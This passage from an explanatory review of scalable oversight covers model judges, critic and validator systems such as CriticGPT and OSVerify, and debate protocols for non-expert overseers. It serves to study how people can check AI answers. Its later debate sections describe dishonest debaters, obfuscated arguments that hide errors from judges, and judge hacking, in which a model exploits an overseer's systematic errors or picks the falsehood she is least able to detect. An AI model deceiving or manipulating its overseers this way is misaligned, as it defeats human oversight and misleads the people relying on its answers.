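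Some judges instead receive a *reference answer*, a correct answer written by an expert, which supplies knowledge the judge may lack. Nagl cites evidence that, without a reference, model judges agree with experts only on questions the judges could have answered themselves. This would make them least reliable where the manager most needs them. But a reference shows only one route to a good answer. When Nagl's group tested a judge on German case solutions, the judge and human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning. A reference also has to exist before the judge can start, and a new question from a hospital rarely comes with one.

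*LegalRewardBench* (2026) combines these methods. Legal annotators used reference answers to write rubrics, and a model scored most answers with them. The benchmark kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed and for which a human annotator agreed with the model about which answer was better. The rubrics provide a stated reason for each preference, but the selection removes close and disputed cases. A judge that does well on the remaining pairs may therefore do worse on the cases a hospital finds difficult.

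### Putting structured questions to the non-expert

The haematologist's rubric covers the medicine, but some criteria should come from the manager. She knows how old the patients are, what the department can afford and how closely its nurses can monitor people after they go home, but she may not realise that the model needs this information. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for drawing out such information before a model does the work.

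The model breaks the task into a tree of small decisions and asks the user closed questions about each one. The user chooses or ranks options, or answers that she doesn't care or doesn't know. After each group of questions, the model records her preferences and revises the remaining questions. Finally, it writes a full specification from her choices.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on specifications for 37 websites. They built a detailed target document from each real site, and a language model played a non-expert user who wanted that site but began with a one-line request. A model judge then measured what percentage of the target's requirements the finished specification met:

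| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The largest improvement Zhou and colleagues report, 54%, is over free conversation with Gemini. The gain over Claude Code, the coding tool used with Claude Sonnet 4.5, was only about two percentage points. For Claude and Gemini, free conversation did worse than asking the user nothing, so how a model asks its questions seems to matter. One hired non-expert also tried ten cases, and the specifications came closer to the targets as the questions went on.

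The simulated users had an advantage over real ones because they could consult the target document before each choice. More importantly, the scores measured whether the specification matched what the user wanted, and a user can want the wrong dose. The method would therefore help the manager most with questions that have no medically correct answer, such as how many extra major bleeds the department would accept to prevent ten clots. If she doesn't know how to answer a question, she can refer it to the haematologist.

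## Finding errors and filtering answers before expert review

A rubric can only catch faults that its author thought of. An overseer can look for other faults using a *critic*, a model that searches an answer for errors, and a *validator*, a model or person that decides whether each alleged error is real and serious.

### Why one alleged error is easier to judge than a whole answer

One olympiad problem concerns a large rectangle cut into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. A model's solution included the false claim that every cut must then run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. Expert annotators marked the solution as correct, but Nie and colleagues later re-examined it and found a counterexample. In it, the top half of a square is one rectangle and the bottom half is divided into two smaller squares. The line between the smaller squares stops halfway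 up instead of running all the way across.

The annotators missed this error, but anyone can confirm it with pencil and paper. Seeing that the error matters takes more knowledge. The later steps of the solution counted moves on the assumption that the pieces were strips, so the proof failed. If the false claim had been a side remark, the proof would still have held. A validator therefore has to decide both whether an alleged error is real and whether the answer depends on it.

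### Early critics and the errors they invented

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, some with the help of up to eight model-written critiques. Reviewers without critiques found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for those with critiques.

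The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' objections were valid. They accepted 71% of the objections from reviewers who had the model's help and 73% from those without it. The model's suggestions therefore increased the number of valid objections without noticeably lowering the share that were valid, though more than a quarter of the objections in each group were rejected.

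Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a flawed summary without being able to identify the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An overseer might therefore ask a critic whether an answer contains an error and, separately, what the error is. If the critic rates the answer as flawed but can't name a flaw, the answer may still deserve a closer look.

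In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, which gave them known errors for training and testing the critic. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

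CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more claims tends to catch more real bugs but also invent more. They could adjust the balance by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but did not know which balance would be best. When people edited CriticGPT's list of bugs, they caught about as many as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims.

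McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on mostly non-code answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that it had found a serious one. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false critique.

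### How OSVerify finds and confirms errors

If every alleged error led to rejection, a critic like CriticGPT would discard many correct answers. Nie and colleagues designed a system called OSVerify to prevent this. It pursues the objective described at the beginning, with a limit *τ*, such as 5%, on the false-rejection rate:

maximise TNR, subject to FNR ≤ *τ*.

To check a proof, a model first splits it in two at a suitable boundary, then splits each half again. It doesn't split parts that are too small to divide usefully. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.

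The critic then examines each piece alongside the problem and the full proof. Without this context, it might report an assumption as missing when the author had stated it a page earlier. For each possible error, the critic quotes the passage, explains what is wrong with it and describes how the error would affect the conclusion. When it examines the whole proof, it also looks for failures that no single passage would reveal, such as a missing case. It may report no errors. A program merges identical reports.

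The validator considers one alleged error at a time. It restates the disputed claim exactly, because the critic may have left out a condition. If the objection relies on a counterexample, the validator has to check that the example satisfies every assumption of the claim. It then labels the error *not real*, *minor* or *substantial*. A minor error is real but does not justify rejecting the proof.

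Nie and colleagues run the validator 16 times on each alleged error and record the share of runs that label it substantial. The proof's score is the highest of these shares. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

Using the highest score makes sense because a single serious error can ruin a proof. But it also means that every false allegation raises the chance of rejecting a correct proof. If a critic makes ten false allegations against each correct proof, and the validator wrongly confirms each allegation with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, nearly 10% of correct proofs will be rejected. A critic that makes many false allegations therefore needs a very reliable validator.

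Someone also has to decide which flaws count as substantial. For olympiad solutions, Nie and colleagues told the validator to reject a proof if a non-trivial argument was missing. For research-level proofs, where experts accept a sketch, they told it to treat a missing derivation as minor if the proof stated the claim it needed and gave a coherent way to reach it that showed no sign of failing. A hospital would have to make similar choices. For example, a missing dose might be minor in a background briefing but substantial in a recommendation to change drugs.

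### How many wrong answers OSVerify catches

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of mathematical solutions with known verdicts. The hardest set, FirstProof-Eval, contains 94 attempts at 20 research-level problems, and 35 of the attempts are correct. They used weaker models as critics and validators to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the overseer.

They compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of the verdicts are negative. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones:

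| Method | Putnam100 (competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The improvement doesn't seem to come only from more computing power. Voting's result on FirstProof-Eval stayed at about 36% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64, and OSVerify also did better than voting when both processed the same amount of text. OSVerify still needs a lot of computing power, processing about 187,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution on Hard2Verify, nearly half of them in the validation step.

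A separate comparison also suggests that judging one error is easier than judging a whole solution. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.90 at separating substantial errors from false or minor ones, but 0.68 at separating wrong solutions from correct ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. However, a stronger model labelled the individual errors, while people labelled the whole solutions, so some of the difference may reflect agreement between the two models.

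Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 alleged errors from other solutions. Training helped most on Putnam100, which resembles much of the training material. It did not help on Hard2Verify, where the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors the critic had found. The remaining wrong solutions passed because the critic had missed their errors, and a better validator can't fix that.

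The test sets are small, and the researchers chose each rejection threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results. FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. A filter that wrongly rejects one of those 35 could plausibly reject more than 10% of correct solutions in a much larger sample.

Nie and colleagues also ran a fairer check, setting the threshold using 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems. With a target of 5%, OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 wrong solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 correct ones. Voting rejected none of either kind, because no threshold could meet the target and still reject anything. This is good evidence that OSVerify works on competition problems, but they did not run the same check on research-level proofs.

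### How much expert time a filter saves

The review-load formula from the beginning converts these percentages into expert time. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, then

reviews per correct answer found = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

The 1 stands for the review of the correct answer, and the rest is the number of wrong answers experts read for each correct one.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 attempted proofs, of which 2% are correct. With the FirstProof-Eval results and a false-rejection rate of 5%, experts would receive:

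| Filter | Wrong proofs | Correct proofs | Reviews per correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 20 | 50 |
| Voting | 628 | 19 | about 34 |
| OSVerify | 412 | 19 | about 23 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 369 | 19 | about 20 |

If each review takes a day, OSVerify would save more than 200 days compared with voting. Experts would still spend over a year reading wrong proofs, and the filter would reject one correct proof. The calculation also assumes that the filter works equally well on new problems. In FirstProof-Eval, 37% of the solutions were correct. On problems so hard that only 2% of solutions are correct, the errors may be subtler and the filter may miss more of them.

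The hospital manager would instead benefit from having fewer wrong answers pass the filter. If her model is right 95% of the time and a filter with the same rates as untrained OSVerify checks 1,000 answers, the filter will reject about 29 wrong answers and 48 correct ones. The share of wrong answers will fall from 5% before filtering to about 2.3% among those that pass. As with the manager's own rejections, sending these 77 rejected answers to the haematologist would be better than discarding them.

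### Eleven preprints and three conjectures

Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that it found non-trivial mistakes in all 11. They say human experts confirmed the mistakes, but they don't name the experts. The papers' main conclusions remained valid after revision.

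This is useful evidence that OSVerify can find errors that OpenAI's own models missed. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of its allegations experts dismissed, so we can't tell how often it raises false alarms. The evidence also shows that a reviewer and a filter need different standards. A reviewer should report a mistake that the author can repair, but a filter that rejected papers for such mistakes might have discarded 11 results that turned out to be right.

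OSVerify also filtered the output of an AI system that attempts open mathematical problems. Together, the two systems produced proofs of three previously open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects number theory with geometry. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and Nie and colleagues say that human experts, again unnamed, then confirmed them.

Two of the proofs appear in a preprint that lists Shurui Liu, who co-wrote the OSVerify paper, as a contributor. The third proof, which Liu rewrote and submitted to a journal, is of a conjecture from an earlier paper by Liu and a co-author. The proofs may well be correct, but the account of how they were confirmed comes from the system's developers. It is also unclear how much OSVerify contributed, because the researchers don't report trying the three problems without it.

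A result on another paper is more informative because it allows a comparison with other reviewers. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Nie and colleagues report that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed the mistake. Liu is also an author of this paper.

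### Treating answers as correct until someone refutes them

OSVerify's scores all depend on solutions whose correct verdicts came from people or reference answers. On the hardest questions, there may be nobody who can supply a correct verdict. In the ICML paper *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute, *critique-resilient correctness*, which counts an answer as correct if a given set of critics, working within a fixed budget, can't find an error that a validator confirms.

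Marro and colleagues used this definition to rank eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a question and its own answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models then tried to show that the answer was wrong or that the question was ambiguous or contradictory. If any of them succeeded, the question was discarded, but a model had up to five attempts to write a good one.

Every other model then answered the surviving questions. The model that had written the question accepted each answer or objected that it was either wrong or too incomplete to check in a reasonable time. The second objection stops a model from winning with an argument nobody can follow.

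The two models could argue about an objection for up to five turns each, and then the six other models voted. If the vote was not unanimous, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. They only had to judge the objection, not the whole answer.

The models gave 1,819 answers to questions that had survived the first stage. The question writers accepted 1,201 of them and objected to 618. The judging models unanimously upheld 566 of the objections, and only 44 went to people. The adjudicators spent about 90 hours on the project, so the method needs relatively little expert time for the number of answers it covers.

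The resulting ranking was similar to the models' ranking in three mathematics competitions, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. This is encouraging, but the eight models differed so much in ability that a fairly crude method could have ranked most of them correctly. A ranking can also be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, but the manager needs a verdict on a single answer.

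Marro and colleagues also asked whether weak models could replace the human adjudicators. Using GPT-3.5 instead did not change the ranking, but people had decided so few of the disputes that even a poor replacement would probably have had little effect.

The researchers also used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to check the other models' work. By GPT-5.4's assessment, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but judged 95% of critiques correctly. This result supports the idea that judging an objection is easier than answering the question. However, a judge can score well by always giving the more common verdict, so the 95% may overstate how well GPT-3.5 could tell good critiques from bad ones.

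### Why an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong

Some of the answers that survived must have been wrong, because they contradicted one another. Marro and colleagues collected 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question in which neither answer had been refuted. GPT-5.4 judged 160 of these pairs (4.2%) incompatible. If GPT-5.4 was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. There may be many more wrong answers, since two answers can agree and both be wrong.

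Up to 18% of the pairs were incompatible when one answer came from GPT-3.5, but no more than 0.4% when both came from the strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. Stronger models do make fewer mistakes, but they may also make the same ones. Their wrong answers would then agree, and a similar model acting as critic might miss the error too.

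The design also made it easier for an answer to survive criticism than the definition suggests. In the second stage, only the model that generated the question checked each answer. If GPT-3.5 had generated the question and found no error in an answer, the answer counted as correct, even though a stronger critic might have refuted it.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that whether an answer survives depends on the particular critics, judges and budget. Survival can also be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In the example with 1,000 proofs, OSVerify with the trained validator passes 388, of which 19 are correct, so a surviving proof has about a 5% chance of being correct, compared with 2% before the check. Survival would be much stronger evidence if the critics rarely missed an error or if most of the answers were correct to begin with.

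A confirmed error is usually stronger evidence against an answer than the absence of one is in its favor, but neither is conclusive. Marro and colleagues assume in their formal argument that validators never confirm a false objection, but real validators sometimes do. Even a real error may not invalidate the conclusion, as in the 11 preprints.

### Fields without short, checkable errors

All these methods require errors that someone can point to. Marro and colleagues call a field *witness-admitting* if a short piece of evidence can expose a wrong answer and someone can check that evidence against a small part of the answer. The evidence might be a counterexample in mathematics or a failed test in programming.

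They say that subjective judgments often lack such evidence, and they leave open whether their method could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. Some factual claims are also hard to refute, especially claims that something exists when nobody has shown how to find it. To refute "some approved drug would work better for these patients", a critic would have to rule out every approved drug. A critic could refute "no trial has reported serious bleeding" much more easily, by finding one trial that did.

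Even in programming, some errors are hard to locate. McAleese and colleagues note that a complex bug may be spread over many lines and be difficult to explain, and they did not test their critic on such bugs. Splitting an answer into smaller pieces may not help if each piece looks fine by itself.

Both kinds of error occur in medicine and law. A critic might point out that the treatment summary misquotes a trial or that a legal opinion relies on a repealed statute, and a non-expert could confirm either by looking it up. But either document could also be wrong without containing a false sentence, if the summary gives too much weight to a few small trials or the opinion relies too heavily on a minor precedent.

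The manager can ask the critic to name the document and passage that would settle whether each alleged error is real. She can look these up herself and ask the haematologist about the objections that no passage would settle.

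## Letting two models argue before a non-expert judge

If the manager hears only from the critic, a false objection can mislead her as easily as the treatment summary can. In a *debate*, two models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train models. Two models take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The manager could use the same rules to judge the treatment summary.

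### A debate about the blood thinner

Suppose the first model argues for the new drug because it halved the rate of clots in a trial of 3,000 patients. The second model objects that the investigators gave too low a dose of the older drug. The first replies that patients received 40 mg a day, as the guideline recommends. The second then cites a page of the published trial that lists the dose as 20 mg.

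The manager could not have judged the recommendation herself, and would not have thought to ask about the dose, but she can open the paper at that page and read the number. If the dose is 20 mg, the second model wins the debate. The new drug may still be better, but then the first model should have cited a trial that used the proper dose.

The argument for debate generalises this example. If a conclusion is false, any argument for it must contain a false claim or a bad inference. The opponent challenges that step, and the first model has to support it with narrower claims, at least one of which will also be false. This repeats until the dispute is about a claim the judge can check. If every claim depends on ten narrower ones and the debate goes four levels deep, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one.

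Irving and his co-authors compare this with results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a proof short enough to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous number of steps.

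"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each image, and two agents competed to convince it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

According to Leike and colleagues, the central assumption behind debate is that telling the truth is easier than lying. They ask whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The case for debate also depends on the honest debater being able to find the false claim.

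### When nobody can find the flaw

Suppose the first model defends the new drug with a calculation that adjusts and combines the thirty trials in 200 steps. One step is wrong, but all of them look plausible. The second model has found that the result is false by a different method, which the manager couldn't follow, but it can't identify the wrong step. If it challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. If it picks a correct step, the first model can truthfully defend that step and win.

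This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments. The manager can't solve the problem by ruling against every argument too complex to check, because a correct calculation with 200 steps would look the same to her.

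One solution is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater can then win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T*.

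The number of human judgments also stays fixed as the argument gets longer. Their example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. However, the debaters must be able to predict human judgments, and someone must be able to spell out the complete reasoning. For the treatment summary, this would include every judgment about how much weight each trial deserves, and the haematologist herself might not be able to write them all down.

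*Prover-estimator debate*, the 2025 protocol, doesn't need the complete argument. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the 200-step example, the estimator can assign a low probability to the steps it is unsure about. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

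The disadvantage is that an estimator can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. If the estimator gives each of 200 independent steps a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. At 99.9% per step, it has an 82% chance. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so the protocol guarantees a win for an honest prover with a correct argument only if that argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion much.

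The original version of this paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors in its July 2026 revision.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the second debater choose which claim to pursue, as in the original debate, but doesn't require that debater to know which claim is false.

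Suppose both sides agree that the department should change its drug if more than half of the 30 trials favour the new one, a crude rule that keeps the arithmetic easy. The first model claims that 20 trials favour the new drug. If its conclusion is false, at most 15 trials do, so at least five of the 20 claims must be false. If the second model picks one of the 20 claims at random, it has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

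If the first model had claimed only 16 favourable trials, a single false claim would reverse the conclusion, and the second model might have only a 1 in 16 chance of finding it. The protocol therefore lets the second model object that an argument is too sensitive to error. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the first model loses at once.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory written ρ. If the second model samples claims optimally, its chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is 4 when 20 trials are favourable and rises to 16 when only 16 are. For an argument that needs all thirty claims to be true, ρ is 30. For an argument that depends entirely on one trial, ρ is 1, because it is clear which claim the second model should pick.

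The chosen claim becomes the subject of the next round, and a person judges the last round. After *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, and at that rate the models would have to repeat the debate about 190 times for a 95% chance of catching the lie. If every claim had thirty parts, checking everything over three rounds would mean examining 27,000 claims. A debater that can predict human verdicts could do most of the sampling itself and show the manager only the false claim it finds.

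Prover-estimator debate gives correct results on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. In the new protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts can use far fewer than about ρ*ᵈ* checks.

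The protocol still depends on everyone agreeing at the start on a rule for combining the smaller claims. Haematologists give more weight to large and careful trials instead of just counting the favourable ones, and choosing those weights may be the judgment the manager can't make.

### How many checks the judge has to make

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Debate Query Complexity* to measure the judge's work. It is the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the right verdict.

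Their main technique is cross-examination. The first debater writes down every intermediate result of a computation, and the second gives the location of one wrong step. The judge reads the location, then checks that step against its two inputs. It takes log₂(*s*) bits to specify one of *s* steps and three more to check it, so the total is at most

log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a computation of a million steps, this is about 23 bits, and for a trillion steps, about 43. The judge uses most of these bits only to find where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't use far fewer bits, because a judge needs at least log₂(*n*) bits whenever the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. Letting the judge check at random hardly reduces the number needed.

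This is encouraging, but it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater can then always find the wrong step, so obfuscation can't occur. A bit in a logical calculation is also much easier to check than a claim that a trial's dose was fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks.

### Experiments with a hidden text

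The first experiments with people and language models had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped model judges under these conditions, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped the judges.

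Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks the same year. When the judge had access to the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

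Debate would be useful to the manager even if it only helped her find evidence. She can open all thirty papers but doesn't have time to read them, so a debater that quotes the right page helps her in the same way the debaters helped judges who couldn't see the story. These results give less reason to expect that debate will help her decide what the page implies.

### Carro's experiment with human judges

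Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair. The debate had three rounds. In each round, both sides wrote up to 100 words at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within the round. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence, read the debate, then chose again. About half of them started with a false general belief about the subject. The analysis covered 507 human decisions.

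| Method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

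Individual debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains (*p* = 0.028 for each, after correction for multiple tests). Consultancy produced no gain, though it made participants more confident.

The 16-point gain from individual debate is less impressive than it looks. These participants started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if the debate had only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

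Carro and colleagues say the benefit of debate seemed to carry over to related questions, because participants scored 58.4% on a question the debate had not covered. But this score was not significantly above chance either. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and experts had not checked them.

Participants were right more often when they were confident. Of those who read a debate on the question they then answered, excluding the mixed groups with models, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and left just over a quarter of the judgments. The manager might therefore act on her confident verdicts and send the others to the haematologist, but about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

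Even without debate, the models did much better than people on these questions. GPT-4o, for example, was right 86% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. An overseer who accepted its answers would have scored higher than every group in the table. Debate may still be worthwhile if she has reason to think a model is trying to deceive her, but this experiment doesn't show that debate works better than accepting an honest model's answers.

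### Why model judges gain less

Carro and colleagues also used models as judges. The table shows how well they did before and after reading the debates when the researchers had not told them to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
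| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, did worse than chance after reading the debates. The stronger judges probably already knew most of the facts, so the debates could add little. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to start from a false belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other proprietary models. These results are hard to interpret, because a judge might keep the false belief only to play its assigned role.

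Elasky and colleagues explain more specifically when debate helps. They used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where software could check the answers. A strong model wrote an answer and defended it. A critic then decided whether to agree, so no model had to defend a position it thought was false. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five model combinations tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones. In the three combinations that improved, the rate at which the judge rejected wrong answers rose by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before.

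Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one combination where debate did not help, the judge, gpt-oss-20b, had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic present, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge often just summarised what the two sides had said.

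Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test both conditions in advance. She can have the critic and the judge grade the same set of answers, for which she already knows the correct verdicts, and compare their scores. She can then read some of the judge's explanations to see whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

In the combinations where debate helped, argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the answer and that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not make consultancy as effective as debate, so the benefit of debate seems to have come from the independent objection.

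### Asking the models to resolve their disagreement

In a debate, a model that finds its opponent's argument convincing still has to oppose it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Two models that gave different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides.

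Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult exam questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models they consulted. These are the average results:

| Method | Judge's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1 |
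| Always accepting the stronger consultant | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judges, consultants and question sets. But an overseer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by accepting its original answer every time. The advantage of disagreement resolution over independent consultants depended on the models. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, compared with 59.3% for independent consultants.

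The judges hardly contributed to the result. The consultants came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Accepting it this often is reasonable if the consultants are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. If they are not, the judge has little chance to catch them. Even honest consultants sometimes agreed on the wrong answer after one had started with the right one.

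Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could evaluate both arguments and learn from the conflict. The manager could also combine the methods by asking two models to identify the crux of their disagreement without asking them to agree. She can look up the answer if the crux is a dose, or ask the haematologist a short, specific question if it is how much weight to give a small trial.

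### Persuasion and judge hacking

Both sides of a debate have a reason to be persuasive, and persuasion doesn't always favour the truth. If the manager tends to believe whichever side gives more figures, both models can supply them, and the one that is better at this may win. Researchers call exploiting a judge's systematic errors in this way *judge hacking*.

An opponent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It can warn the manager that a figure is irrelevant, but if she can't tell whether that's true, she has to decide which model to trust. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who show that systematic judging errors could allow a dishonest debater to win. They also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a model judge during training.

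Carro's human results don't measure this danger well. The researchers chose which false statements the models had to defend, and the models had not learned to deceive these judges. A model that wanted to mislead the manager would choose the falsehood she was least able to detect. The judges' average accuracy on assigned falsehoods may therefore be much higher than her accuracy against such a model.

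The manager can limit the effect of persuasion by basing her verdict on what she has checked herself. If the second model says the dose was 20 mg, she should check the trial report before reading the first model's explanation of why the dose doesn't matter. She can also record which claim decided her verdict and ask a colleague to check that claim without seeing the debate. These precautions won't help much with a claim that no document can settle.

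### When to use debate

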